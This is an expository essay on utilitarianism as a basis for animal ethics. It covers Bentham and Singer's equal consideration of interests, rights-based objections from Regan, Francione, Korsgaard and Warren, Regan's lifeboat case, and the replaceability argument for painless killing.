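# Utilitarianism as a basis for animal ethics: the main objections and the consequentialist replies

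## What utilitarianism asks of us in our treatment of animals

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This definition gives humans no special place. An animal that can feel pain has a welfare, so its pain counts toward the total along with everyone else's. For this reason, utilitarians have been among the most prominent defenders of animals since the late eighteenth century. The best known is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped launch the modern animal protection movement. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), he wrote, "I am a vegetarian because I am a utilitarian."

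Some of utilitarianism's sharpest critics care about animals as much as Singer does. The American philosopher Tom Regan and other defenders of the rights view hold that animals have rights that benefits to others cannot override, above all the right not to be treated as mere resources for us. They object that utilitarianism permits some use and killing of animals because it weighs total gains against total losses, and that it makes animals' protection depend on calculations nobody can do reliably. Many consequentialists reply that a sensible follower of their theory would adopt strict rules against using animals rather than calculate case by case.

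In Singer's utilitarianism, a whale's welfare matters for the whale's sake, whether or not anyone has a use for the whale. The theory's name can mislead, because in everyday English a "utilitarian" attitude to whales is that of the whaler, who sees them as oil and meat. Singer complained that even the distinguished philosopher Stuart Hampshire had described utilitarianism as a theory that "places men at the very center of the universe," which is close to the opposite of Singer's own view.

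### The three parts of the theory

Utilitarianism combines three claims, and a person can accept one without the others. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished them in 1987 as "consequentialism", "welfarism" and "sum-ranking". *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* (Benicourt, 2008) quotes the passage at length.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, so no way of treating animals is wrong in itself. Caging, killing or eating an animal is wrong if and only if we could have done something else with a better outcome. Singer accepts this. He treats vegetarianism as a means to an end, and thinks that whether we ought to practise it depends on the facts of our situation. Judging acts only by their consequences also makes the theory more demanding than most. Jeff Sebo, in *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals*, points out that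 a utilitarian draws no basic moral line between domesticated and wild animals. A deer starving in a forest has as strong a claim on our help as a pig suffering as badly on a farm, if we can help the deer as easily.

Welfarism is the view that only welfare makes an outcome good or bad. Beauty, rarity, naturalness and dignity therefore matter only insofar as they affect some creature's welfare. For example, a trainer who dresses a chimpanzee as a waiter does nothing wrong on this view unless it makes the chimpanzee or someone else worse off. Every being that can have good or bad experiences counts. Sebo reports an emerging consensus that all vertebrates qualify, including fishes. Many experts think octopuses probably qualify and sponges almost certainly do not. Sebo thinks the only reasonable stance on insects is that they might.

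Sum-ranking requires utilitarians to judge an outcome by adding up the welfare in it. Where it is uncertain whether a creature feels anything, they can multiply the probability that it does by the amount it would feel. Sebo supposes, for illustration, that an ant is 20 to 40 per cent likely to be sentient and that a sentient ant could feel 10 to 20 units of happiness or suffering at a time. The ant's expected capacity is then between 2 units (0.2 × 10) and 8 units (0.4 × 20). An elephant's would be far higher, so anyone who can save only one ant or one elephant should save the elephant. But there are hundreds of thousands of elephants and, by Sebo's figure, more than a quadrillion ants, or at least a billion for every elephant. Unless an elephant's expected capacity is at least a billion times an ant's, ants matter more in total.

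Critics are also troubled that, once everyone's welfare goes into one sum, a large enough gain to others can always make up for a loss to one being, whether human or animal.

### Bentham's question and equal consideration

Most earlier Western moral philosophers gave animals little or no standing of their own. Aristotle thought that they exist for the sake of man, and Kant held that we have no direct duties to them. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who gave utilitarianism its classical form, disagreed. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves. The French, he wrote, had already seen that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor, and people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs or the hairiness of its skin is no better a reason.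 He also rejected reason and speech as tests for legal protection, since a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old infant. The question to ask about animals, he concluded, is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

Bentham's remarks about meat, a few lines earlier, are less often quoted. He had no objection to eating animals, because "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse." He thought that animals do not spend their lives dreading death as we do, and that a slaughterer can give them a quicker and less painful death than nature would. But he could find no reason to allow tormenting them. The most famous statement of the utilitarian case for animals therefore condemns cruelty but permits killing, and utilitarians have argued ever since over whether killing is permissible.

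Singer turned Bentham's question into a principle, the equal consideration of interests. An interest, roughly, is anything that makes a being's life go better or worse for it, such as avoiding pain or having company. The principle is that we must give like interests the same weight in every being our action affects, whatever its species. This doesn't require us to treat all beings alike, because their interests differ. A pig, for example, has no interest in learning to read. Singer's "All Animals Are Equal," from *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), argues that concern for a child's welfare requires that we teach the child to read, while concern for a pig's may require little more than leaving it with other pigs.

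Beings can also differ in how much they have at stake in the same kind of event. Suppose a man and a pig are each due to have a painful operation next week. If the man dreads his all week and the pig cannot foresee its own, the man suffers more overall, and his operation counts for more. The pain of the incision, if equally bad, counts equally in both. On this principle, someone with a single dose of painkiller ought to give it to whichever of the two hurts more, and that may be the pig. Many people find this hard to accept. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought utilitarianism was plainly refuted by the fact that it might oblige us to sacrifice human happiness to the pleasure of pigs or geese. Singer replies that our settled convictions are poor evidence here, because they grew up in a culture that ignored animals' interests.

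Utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which is the older view, or of the satisfaction of preferences, meaning getting what one wants. Sen traced the preference view to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but Benicourt shows from the texts that Sidgwick meant pleasure, as Bentham and John Stuart Mill did, so the preference view came later. The choice hardly matters for pain, since an animal in pain wants it to stop. It matters for killing, because a painless death deprives an animal of its future pleasures on the older view, while on the preference view the loss depends on whether the animal had any wants about its future.

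### How many animals, and how they live

Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to United Nations figures compiled in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Most were chickens. The total rose by about 1.85 per cent from the year before, roughly twice as fast as the human population. The United Nations records fish by weight, so their numbers must be estimated. Fishcount estimates that 133 billion farmed finfish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. Its estimate for farmed crustaceans is 630 billion, with a still wider range.

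The share that live in factory farms is much less certain, partly because the term has no agreed definition. American estimates rely on official categories for farms that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year, regardless of how much room each animal has. Hannah Ritchie's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (Our World in Data, 2023) reports an estimate on this basis that 99 per cent of American livestock were factory-farmed in 2022. Its global estimates are 74 per cent of farmed land animals, and 94 per cent when farmed fish are included.

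Those world figures come from Anthis and Anthis (2019), *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*. They warn that the land figure relies on an older source with an unclear method, and they count virtually all farmed fish as factory-farmed. Their figures are also shares of the animals alive at one moment. Factory-farmed chickens live for only a few weeks, so more generations are raised each year, and the factory-farmed share of animals killed each year is probably higher than 74 per cent. *Factory Farming* (2025), by the charity World Animal Protection, puts production at 76 billion factory-farmed animals in 2020, which would be consistent with a higher share, though the charity campaigns against the industry. A reasonable working figure is that three quarters or more of farmed land animals are factory-farmed.

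### Use, harm, exploitation and rights

We use an animal when we make it, its body or its products serve a purpose of ours, and we harm it when we leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Use and harm often occur together, but a walker who gathers wool that sheep have left on a fence uses the sheep without harming them.

Some writers use "exploitation" only for taking unfair advantage of an animal at a cost to the animal, while others apply it whenever we treat an animal as a resource for our own ends, even if the animal benefits. Sebo speaks of exploiting farmed animals whose lives contain more happiness than suffering, but those animals are still slaughtered, so the example does not show that he would use the word where there was no harm. World Animal Protection says that it works to end animal exploitation, but it also recommends buying from small farmers who look after their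 animals, so it can hardly mean every kind of farming.

Defenders of the rights view understand a right as a claim that others may not override for the sake of a greater gain. On this view, a surgeon may not take a healthy man's kidney without his consent, even to save two other patients. Utilitarians use the word more loosely. Singer called his own talk of animal rights a concession to popular rhetoric, and Sebo defends rights as protections that we have reason to grant because lives go better when we do.

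### Four cases

A hen in a factory farm lives indoors on a site with tens of thousands of other birds, in too little space to behave as hens do, and is slaughtered when she lays too few eggs. A simple utilitarian, who judges each act by its own results, weighs her suffering against the cheap eggs and the jobs that the system provides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, Lori Gruen asks whether abolishing factory farms would cause more suffering or frustration than it would end, and thinks it reasonable to predict that it would not. Singer adds that people would lose only the difference in pleasure between eating animal products and eating something else. The simple utilitarian therefore condemns the farm. Regan condemns it too, but he denied that Singer had done enough of the calculation to reach that verdict, and he thinks the wrong done to the hen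 should not depend on a calculation at all. Other critics ask whether one shopper who stops buying eggs spares any hens.

A cow has a good life, grazing with her herd for years, until a farmer kills her without pain or warning and sells the meat. Bentham would see nothing to regret. But *Can They Suffer?* (2022), the 1000-Word Philosophy essay on Bentham, explains that a utilitarian can object on his own terms, because the cow has lost the pleasures still ahead of her, and these may exceed the pleasure people take in eating her. The simple utilitarian's answer depends on that comparison and on whether the farmer will raise an equally happy cow in her place, in which case total pleasure may not fall. Gruen notes that utilitarians would judge the painless killing of a happy animal to be justified if people would otherwise go hungry. Singer grants that in some circumstances there may be no direct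 utilitarian objection to such a killing, though he denies that people who buy ordinary commercial meat are in those circumstances. A defender of rights will say that the farmer had no right to take the cow's life, however pleasant he had made it.

The philosopher Cora Diamond remarked in 1978 that a vegetarian of Singer's sort should be "perfectly happy to eat" a lamb that a car has just hit, which she found curious. Singer replied that this is curious only if one assumes that vegetarians must think eating meat is always wrong, and he does not think so. The lamb is already dead, nobody killed it for food, and eating it leaves no animal worse off. A simple utilitarian would eat it, or at least see no wrong in doing so. The critic will ask why nobody reasons this way about a person killed on the same road, and whether someone who sees a lamb as a fellow creature could see its body as food.

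In the last case, researchers infect a few dozen animals with a disease and learn something that spares many thousands of people from it. If the benefits outweigh the animals' suffering and no less harmful method would yield the same knowledge, a simple utilitarian thinks the experiment is right. Sebo observes that utilitarianism not only permits such harms but requires them when they do the most good possible. Because utilitarianism gives species no weight in itself, a utilitarian must be ready to reach the same verdict about human subjects with no more at stake than the animals. A defender of the rights view thinks the experiment is wrong however great the human need, because it uses the animals as a means to other people's health. A more practical objection is that the harm to the animals is certain while the benefit is only hoped for, and that the people who estimate the benefit are usually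 the ones who want to run the experiment.

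## The rights view and its case against utilitarianism

Regan would have forbidden an experiment that spared thousands of people a disease, even if the animals in it felt no pain. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985), an essay that condenses his 1983 book of the same title, he located the basic wrong in "the system that allows us to view animals as our resources." He held that a veal calf's loneliness or the pain of a chimpanzee with electrodes in her brain makes this wrong worse, but that it would still be wrong without such suffering. He therefore wanted to end animal research and commercial animal farming entirely, along with hunting and trapping for profit or sport.

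### From human rights to animal rights

Regan began with the duties humans have to one another. He asked which moral theory explains those duties best, and then whether that theory could consistently leave animals out.

Contractarians hold that morality consists of rules that people agree to live by. In the crudest version, a dog is protected only if enough of the rule-makers are fond of dogs. Regan objected that this version would also leave unpopular humans unprotected, and would make apartheid acceptable if few white South Africans had minded it. John Rawls's more refined version makes the contractors ignore their own race, sex and talents when they choose the rules. Regan thought it still gives us no direct duties to people who lack a sense of justice, such as young children, and he was sure that someone who tortures a child wrongs the child. He also thought it was not enough to tell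 people to be kind and not cruel, because kindness is a matter of motive, and a generous racist who is kind to members of his own race may still act unjustly.

Utilitarianism improves on these views by giving everyone's like interests the same weight. Regan admired this, but he thought we need an equality of individuals. He proposed that each of us has inherent value as an individual, which does not depend on how useful, talented, popular or happy we are. He first argued that this idea best explains why we may not enslave people or kill them for gain, and then asked who has such value.

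Inherent value cannot rest on intelligence or reason, since some human beings have little of either and we rightly refuse to treat them as things. Regan thought the genius and the severely disabled child are alike in that each is a "subject-of-a-life." Jeff Sebo's handbook chapter *Animal Rights* (2025) quotes the definition from Regan's 1983 book. Subjects-of-a-life have beliefs, desires, perception, memory, emotions and a sense of their own future, and they can act to get what they want. Each remains the same individual over time, and its life goes well or badly for it, whatever its use to anyone else. Cows, pigs and dogs fit this description as well as many human beings do, so Regan concluded that they have inherent value too.

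Regan drew the line at mentally normal mammals a year old or more because they were the animals least open to dispute. Some readers took him to mean that no other animals counted. In his preface to the 2004 edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, he protested that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value, that birds very probably qualify and that fish may. We can know that some individuals have inherent value without knowing all who do, just as a person can know that they are entitled to vote without knowing how many others are.

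Regan also held that everyone who has inherent value has it equally. If it came in degrees, something such as intelligence or virtue would have to determine the degree. Regan called theories of this kind perfectionist and, as Mary Anne Warren (1987) reports in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, answered that people since Aristotle have used them to defend slavery and the subjection of women. And if a pig's lack of reason lowered its value, the same lack would lower a human being's value. R. G. Frey, a utilitarian critic, objected that the life of someone in the last stages of dementia is plainly not as valuable as a normal adult's. Regan replied that Frey had confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it.

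Regan derives the right to respectful treatment from equal inherent value. If individuals have a value that does not depend on their usefulness, we fail to respect it when we treat them merely as means to the best total outcome. We therefore have a duty to each of them not to treat them this way, and a duty not to harm them without a special justification such as self-defence. Regan defines a right as the valid claim that corresponds to such a duty. Kant had said something similar about rational agents. Regan extended it to "moral patients," including infants and animals, who can be wronged but cannot be held responsible for doing wrong.

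### The cup and Aunt Bea

Regan argued that utilitarians regard individuals as cups that hold sweet or bitter liquid, and value only the liquid. On this view, the satisfactions in you, me or a pig matter, and we are only the receptacles that hold them. A utilitarian can reply that pleasure is always good *for* someone, so caring about a pig's pleasure means caring about the pig. This is a fair reply, but a utilitarian would still sacrifice one individual's satisfactions if that produced a greater total.

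Regan illustrated the implications of utilitarianism with a story about his imaginary Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and sour, but in good health and wants to go on living. He will inherit her money and needs it now. If he kills her with the help of a crooked doctor, he will make a fortune and, to reduce his taxes, give a large sum to a children's hospital. Many children and their families will be better off, nobody will find out, and he will not feel guilty. Regan argued that utilitarianism would make the murder his duty, and that any theory with this result must be wrong.

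Many consequentialists answer that no real nephew could know all this, and that people who feel free to calculate about murder do far more harm than people who refuse to consider it. This would not meet Regan's objection. He thought the murder wrong because of what it does to Aunt Bea, but on this account the rule against murder would protect her only because nephews miscalculate. Some utilitarians accept that the murder would be right in such a case. Regan remarked that Frey, when shown such implications, only held to the theory more firmly.

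Much therefore depends on how far we should trust our firm convictions about particular cases. Regan judged moral theories by their consistency, precision, scope and simplicity, and by how well they fit our intuitions, meaning the beliefs we keep after thinking about them coolly, impartially and with the relevant facts. He granted that a good theory might lead us to give up some of these beliefs, and that passing his tests would not prove a theory true. Singer trusts such convictions much less. Anyone who agrees with Singer can dismiss the Aunt Bea case, but will also have to dismiss similar cases in which the victim is a child.

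Both of these charges would stand even if the utilitarian sums favoured vegetarianism, which Regan had doubted in 1980.

### Why reform is not enough

Some people who believe in animal rights condemn factory farms but accept traditional ones, or condemn cosmetics testing but accept cancer research. Regan wrote that he no longer understood this reasoning. A calf raised on straw with companions and a calf raised alone in a stall both end up as veal, and the farmer treats both as renewable resources that exist for us. Better conditions remove some suffering, which Regan welcomed, but the farmer still treats the calf as a resource.

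He applied the same reasoning to laboratories. "Lab animals are not our tasters; we are not their kings," he wrote. He objected to both trivial and promising medical research on animals, because we would not accept harming Aunt Bea for either. He therefore thought larger cages, fewer animals and more anaesthetic were not enough, and called for the complete replacement of animals in research.

Regan compared abolishing these institutions to abolishing slavery, a practice he thought wrong whatever its effect on total welfare. The comparison is persuasive for practices that confine and kill, but less so for uses that leave an animal no worse off, because the uses Regan condemned harm animals "in the process of treating them as our resources."

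### Francione and the right not to be property

In *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism* (1996), the American law professor Gary Francione starts from the observation that the law divides the world into persons and things, and puts animals among the things. A person has at least some interests that others may not trade away for good consequences, but an owner may trade away any interest of an animal, including its life, for a benefit as small as the amusement of a rodeo crowd.

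Francione borrows the idea of a basic right from the political philosopher Henry Shue, who meant a right without which nobody can enjoy any other. Shue's main example is physical security, since the right to vote is of little use to a person whom anyone may kill at will. Francione argues that property cannot have this security, so animals first need the right not to be property. This leaves open what further rights they should have, just as the abolition of slavery only began the debate about the rights of the people it freed. But this right alone rules out using animals for food, clothing, experiments and entertainment.

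Francione also claims that rights guide conduct better than utilitarianism does. Singer wrote in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that theories built on rules need complicated rankings and exceptions before anyone can apply them, while utilitarians can go straight to their goal. Francione thinks the opposite is true of our dealings with animals. In his view, someone who accepts that animals are not property knows at once not to eat them, wear them or experiment on them. A follower of Singer must first predict the consequences and then compare pains across species. Predictions are disputed even among utilitarians, since Singer and Frey disagree about what would follow from abolishing factory farming. On comparing pains, Singer suggests that some kind of blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt a horse as much as a slap hurts a baby, but says he does not know which kind. Memory and anticipation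 complicate the comparison, and if the question is about killing, so does the animal's capacity to have desires for the future. Francione also finds it unclear whether Singer wants individuals to seek the best total outcome or just to reduce suffering.

Francione admits that rights leave difficult cases, such as building homes that people need on land where animals live, or taking medicines that companies have tested on animals. He also does not expect immediate abolition. He thinks that advocates should mostly spend their limited time on education, protests and boycotts, because owners' interests will nearly always prevail over animals' interests under any reform that leaves animals as property.

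Francione is right that the rights view gives a quicker answer about farms and laboratories, but this does not show that the answer is correct, since a rule that we may do anything we like to animals would be just as easy to apply. His argument also works best against people who calculate the consequences of every choice. A consequentialist who has adopted a rule against eating animals can decide what to eat as quickly as Francione can.

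### Korsgaard's Kantian argument

Kant denied that we have direct duties to animals because he held that only rational beings are ends in themselves. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant left his argument unfinished.

As she reads Kant, when I pursue something because it is good for me, I treat it as good absolutely, meaning that every rational being has reason to respect my pursuit of it so long as I wrong nobody. I demand that others not interfere, and perhaps that they help me if I am in need. Others make the same demands on me, and the laws we make for one another unite us in a moral community. Kant excluded animals from that community because they cannot make or obey such laws.

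Korsgaard asks what entitles me to treat my own good as something others must respect. She thinks part of the answer is simply that I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad. The same is true of a rabbit, so I cannot consistently make this claim for myself and ignore it in the rabbit's case. The rabbit will never owe me anything in return, which makes our relations with animals different from our relations with people, but the claim does not depend on reciprocity.

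A stricter Kantian could reply that my good deserves respect because I, a rational being, have chosen it. This seems right about careers and hobbies, but less so about pain. When a man in agony thinks others should help him, his reason isn't that he has chosen to want relief.

Korsgaard also offers a reason for refusing to add up welfare across individuals. If pain is bad in itself, as most utilitarians think, two pains are worse than one. But if my pain is bad because it is bad for me, and yours because it is bad for you, there is no "joint creature" for whom the two together are worse. She grants that the issue is difficult. If we cannot add harms at all, for example, it is hard to explain why a rescuer who can reach either one drowning person or five should go to the five.

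She concludes that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong, and would be wrong even if animals' pain always mattered less to them than ours does to us. She thinks people who accept such experiments are usually inconsistent, because they weigh costs against benefits when the subjects are animals but treat human beings as sacrosanct.

### Warren's doubts about inherent value

Warren thought that animals have rights but that Regan's argument for them fails at its central idea, inherent value. Regan says that inherent value does not depend on things such as usefulness or happiness, but he says very little about what it is. He calls it a postulate that we need to escape the absurdities of utilitarianism. Warren replied that if inherent value rests on some natural property, we could explain why that property matters and do without inherent value. If it rests on no such property,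 she saw no reason to believe in it.

She also asked why it should belong only to subjects-of-a-life. If what matters is that a life can go better or worse for the individual living it, every sentient being seems to qualify, including those with no sense of the future. Many later rights theorists agree. According to Sebo's chapter, Francione holds that sentience is all an animal needs to have the right not to be treated as a resource. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka ground rights in being a vulnerable self with experiences. Martha Nussbaum grounds them in the striving of sentient animals toward the goals of their form of life.

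Lowering the threshold in this way makes Warren's other objection more pressing. On Regan's view inherent value has no degrees, so a spider has either the same right to life as you or no such right, and we do not know which. Regan recommended giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Warren answered that in many climates people can hardly live without swatting mosquitoes and killing cockroaches, and that few of us can pay someone to sweep the ants from our path.

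Her alternative, the "weak animal rights" view, gives rights to all sentient animals, but those rights are stronger the more likely the animal is to be sentient and the more mentally sophisticated it is. On this view, we may not make an animal suffer without a compelling reason or kill it without a good one. Persons have stronger rights because they can settle their conflicts by reasoning together, whereas we cannot negotiate with rats in our houses. Infants cannot negotiate either, but Warren said that we protect them because we love them and because all of us were once infants. Regan had already rejected this sort of answer in discussing contractarianism, because it makes a child's safety depend on other people's feelings.

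### The dog in the lifeboat

In his 1983 book, Regan imagined four normal adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can carry only four of them. If nobody goes overboard, all will drown. He concluded that the dog should go, and that the answer would be the same if the choice were between one human being and a million dogs.

Regan had two principles for conflicts in which innocent individuals will be harmed whatever we do. If each individual stands to lose equally, the miniride principle (short for "minimize overriding") tells us to override the rights of the few rather than the many, so we should save two dogs rather than one. If one individual would be left worse off than any of the others would be, the worse-off principle tells us to spare that individual, however many others must bear a lesser harm. C. E. Abbate's *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* explains how this applies to the lifeboat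 case. Regan held that death harms us by taking away our opportunities for satisfaction, and that a normal human being has more of these, and more kinds of them, than a dog. Each dog would therefore lose less than the human, and Regan refused to add the dogs' losses together.

Singer found this hard to follow when he reviewed the book for *The New York Review of Books* in January 1985. If the dog has the same inherent value as the people regardless of the satisfactions in its life, why does Regan count satisfactions to decide who drowns? And if he can compare one life with another this way, why can't he add up several? Singer asked whether Regan would also drown a million dogs to save a chimpanzee or a rhesus monkey.

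Regan answered in *The New York Review of Books* that April. He wrote that respecting individuals equally requires weighing the harm each one faces fairly, and that nobody has a right to have their lesser harm count for more than someone else's greater one. It would be equally right to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog if each human had less to lose than the dog. This answers the charge that unequal treatment contradicts equal value. Singer himself does not think that giving the only painkiller to the patient in more pain slights the other. But under the worse-off principle, a single death still outweighs a million deaths that are each slightly less bad.

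Singer's more damaging question was why we may throw a dog out of a lifeboat to save people but may not kill one painlessly in an experiment for the same purpose. Regan answered that researchers force animals to bear risks they would not otherwise face so that others may benefit. The dog in the lifeboat was already in as much danger as everyone else, and nobody had violated its rights to put it there.

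Singer then imagined a new virus fatal to both dogs and humans, where the only hope for any of the sick is to experiment on some of them. Here too, everyone is in equal danger and nobody has been coerced. If the dog may be thrown overboard, Singer argued, researchers may experiment on a sick dog. And if numbers do not count, they may experiment on a million sick dogs rather than one human, which no utilitarian would allow. He cited the philosopher Dale Jamieson's point that before pulling drowning people into our boat, we do not ask whether they fell or were pushed.

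Singer seems to have the stronger argument here. Abbate reports that Regan's principles apply when we can save one innocent individual only by harming another who would come to harm even if we did nothing. The sick dog in Singer's case fits that description. In his 2004 preface, Regan replied that bringing an animal into a laboratory to be used for human benefit already violates its right to respect. This is true of the healthy animals that laboratories actually use, but it doesn't explain why it would be wrong to use a dog that is already dying.

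A rights theorist has a better defence, which is that only the experiment uses the dog as a means. The people in the lifeboat need only the space the dog takes up, so they would be just as well off if it had never been aboard. The patients need the dog's body. One reader who commented on Regan's preface made a similar point about human beings. Even if there were a fair way to decide whether a baby, an eighteen-year-old or an eighty-year-old must leave a sinking boat, that would not make it acceptable to experiment on the chosen person in ordinary life. A theorist who accepts this argument can forbid the virus experiment, but must then let all the patients die, including the dog.

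Francione thinks the lifeboat example does not matter much, because even if Regan is wrong about it, the argument against treating animals as property is unaffected. Others want Regan to change his theory but disagree about how. Rem Edwards (1993), in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, thinks Regan should give up the claim that all subjects-of-a-life have equal worth. Abbate thinks he should keep that claim and stop ranking the value of lives. Regan wrote in 2004 that rational beings can have a higher satisfaction, that of thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate objects that this would rank some human lives lower, including those of people who find fulfilment in caring for particular people. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) continues the dispute, discussing a proposal to save the human because human experiences have greater value.

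Singer ended his reply by saying that his philosophical differences with Regan "hardly matter" in a society that still accepts animal experiments. He thought there were good utilitarian arguments for abolishing such experiments immediately, because abolition would spare animals immense suffering, the lost benefits were at best uncertain, and scientists would have every incentive to develop other methods.

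### How strong are animals' rights?

Some recent rights theorists, unlike Regan, let numbers outweigh a right. Sebo's chapter distinguishes absolute rights, which we may never violate as a means to some other end, from threshold rights, which we may violate if enough is at stake. Suppose we may kill one individual to save a million others of the same kind. If all rights weigh the same, we may also kill one human to save a million ants. If a right's weight is proportional to the interest it protects, and a human's interest in survival is a million times an ant's, we may kill a human only to save at least a trillion ants (a million times a million), but may kill an ant to save a single human. Shelly Kagan would lower the weight of animals' rights still further, because he thinks the interests of less autonomous beings matter less.

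Species membership is also being discussed again as a basis for rights. Raffael Fasel's *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2025) defends such an account and denies that it reflects a "human-first mindset."

Threshold rights also offer an answer to Warren's problem about spiders. Sebo suggests that we could discount rights for uncertainty in the same way as an ant's welfare, multiplying their weight by the probability that the animal has them. This requires rights to have finite weight, so it works badly for absolute rights, because an infinite weight multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. An absolutist would have to respect every creature that might conceivably have rights, or else ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Proposed cut-offs range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion.

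But finite rights can be outweighed, which is what Regan was trying to prevent. If the threshold is again a million and a mouse's interest in living is a thousandth of a person's, researchers could kill one mouse to save a thousand people, and three dozen mice to save 36,000.

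## Judging each case by its consequences, including painless killing

Utilitarians who judge each case by its consequences accept killing 36 mice to save 36,000 people. Many of them also think a farmer may kill a healthy, contented animal just for its meat, provided the killing is painless and another contented animal takes its place. This second view troubles people more. Philosophers call the reasoning behind it the replaceability argument.

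### The pig's interest in bacon

The best-known early version comes from Leslie Stephen's *Social Rights and Duties* (1896). Stephen thought the argument from humanity was the weakest argument for vegetarianism. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, adding that if all the world were Jewish there would be no pigs. He reasoned that people who eat one pig also pay for the next, so the life they create makes up for the life they cut short. Nicolas Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, also traces the idea back to Bentham, but Bentham's remarks about meat don't mention the animals that farmers breed as replacements.

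The English campaigner Henry Salt answered within the year in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896). He imagined the pig protesting that nobody had consulted it about being born, and that it had not bought its life on condition of being butchered. "It cannot be shown to be an advantage to the Pig to be born," he concluded. He returned to the subject in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), after the clergyman Dean Inge had repeated Stephen's remark. Salt wrote that we can call an existing animal happy or unhappy but can say nothing about one that does not exist, so nobody can compare the two conditions and find that the animal has gained. He also thought the argument would excuse almost any treatment. In 1883 Sir Herbert Maxwell had told the House of Commons that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. Fox-hunters made much the same claim about the fox, as did vivisectors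 about the guinea-pigs they bred.

Salt's point about non-existence is a good answer to Stephen's claim, but a utilitarian does not need that claim. She can agree that being born does the pig no favour and still think that a world that includes the pig's happy life is better than one without it. She also need not excuse whatever we do to an animal that owes us its life, because once the pig exists, its owner can treat it well or badly, and she will compare those two options. The philosopher Stephen Clark, commenting on a chapter by Singer, observed that children born into slavery owed their existence to their parents' capture, which was no reason to keep them as slaves. Salt's warning has more force when the farmer will breed the animal only on terms that suit him. If the choice is between a barely tolerable life and no life, a utilitarian who thinks it good to add happy lives may have to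 approve of the barely tolerable one.

The argument has continued to attract defenders, including the American food writer Michael Pollan, the British chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, and the philosophers Gary Varner and Singer's Oxford teacher R. M. Hare. In reply to Salt's objection, Hare wrote that happy people are glad that they exist, so they are presumably comparing their existence with non-existence. This doesn't seem to follow, since a woman can be glad of her life because it is good without supposing that she would have been worse off if she had never existed.

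### One cow for twenty years, or ten for two

This invented example shows where utilitarians disagree. A farmer has enough grass for one cow at a time, and each year of a good life gives a cow one unit of welfare. He can let one cow live for 20 years, or he can kill her painlessly at age two, replace her, and repeat this until ten cows have lived two years each. The total welfare is 20 units either way (1 × 20 or 10 × 2).

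On the total view, welfare added by creating new beings counts as much as welfare given to existing ones, so the two outcomes are equally good as far as the cows' welfare goes. Other effects then decide the matter. Ten carcasses give people more meat than one, which favours the killing, while any fear at slaughter or distress in the rest of the herd counts against it. The cows' own welfare can also tip the balance. Suppose the old cow is lame for her last six years, and each of those years is worth only half a unit. Her life then contains 17 units (14 + 3), against 20 for the series, so the total view would favour killing her even if nobody ate the meat. R. G. Frey, commenting on Singer's chapter, noted that replacing animals with happier ones might seem not just permissible but required.

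On the prior-existence view, the only beings who count are those who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. When the first cow is two years old, she counts but her nine successors do not, because they will exist only if the farmer kills her. Killing her therefore means a loss of 18 units, which no other cow's gain can make up for, so the killing is wrong unless people gain more than 18 units from the meat. Oddly, the view gives no reason against breeding a cow who will have only two good years, but it does give a reason against killing her at the end of them.

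If the cows' lives are bad, the argument fails on either view. If each year is worth minus one unit, the single long life and the series both total minus 20 units. Killing the first cow spares her 18 bad years, but replacing her adds the same amount of misery back. The best thing the farmer can do is breed no cows.

### Singer's limits on the argument

In the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer dismissed Stephen's argument because it seemed to require benefiting a being who does not exist, which he called nonsense. He later became less sure. Most of us think we would harm a child by conceiving it if we knew its life would be short and painful. If we can harm a child by creating it, it is hard to explain why we cannot also benefit one by creating it.

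By the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer held that anyone who accepts the total view must accept the replaceability argument in principle (Singer 2011, extracted as *Taking Life*). But he set three limits on it as a defence of eating meat.

It cannot defend factory farming, because animals there seem to have lives with more bad in them than good. Both Pollan and Fearnley-Whittingstall accept this, and tell people to avoid factory-farmed products.

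The argument that raising animals for meat is good because it creates happy lives also has implications that meat-eaters don't want. If creating happy lives is good, we should presumably fill the planet with as many happy beings as possible. Since small animals need less than we do, that would mean replacing most human beings with something like mice. A meat-eater may answer that happy people are worth more than happy mice. But then he should want more people, and the earth can feed more people on crops than on animals, except on land suitable only for pasture. The argument therefore supports only grazing animals on such land, which Hare thought might even be a duty.

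The argument must also apply to human beings at the same mental level as the animals. Singer imagines that parents can order a clone of each newborn child, modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live apart and are as happy as well-kept babies, until surgeons painlessly kill them and give their organs to the people they were cloned from. The sale of the organs pays for the next generation of clones. Suppose Buddhists refuse to take part. Someone following Leslie Stephen's reasoning could tell them that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, since there would be no clones if everyone were Buddhist. Singer thinks it is hard to accept this reasoning for pigs and reject it for clones, unless one favours human beings simply for being human.

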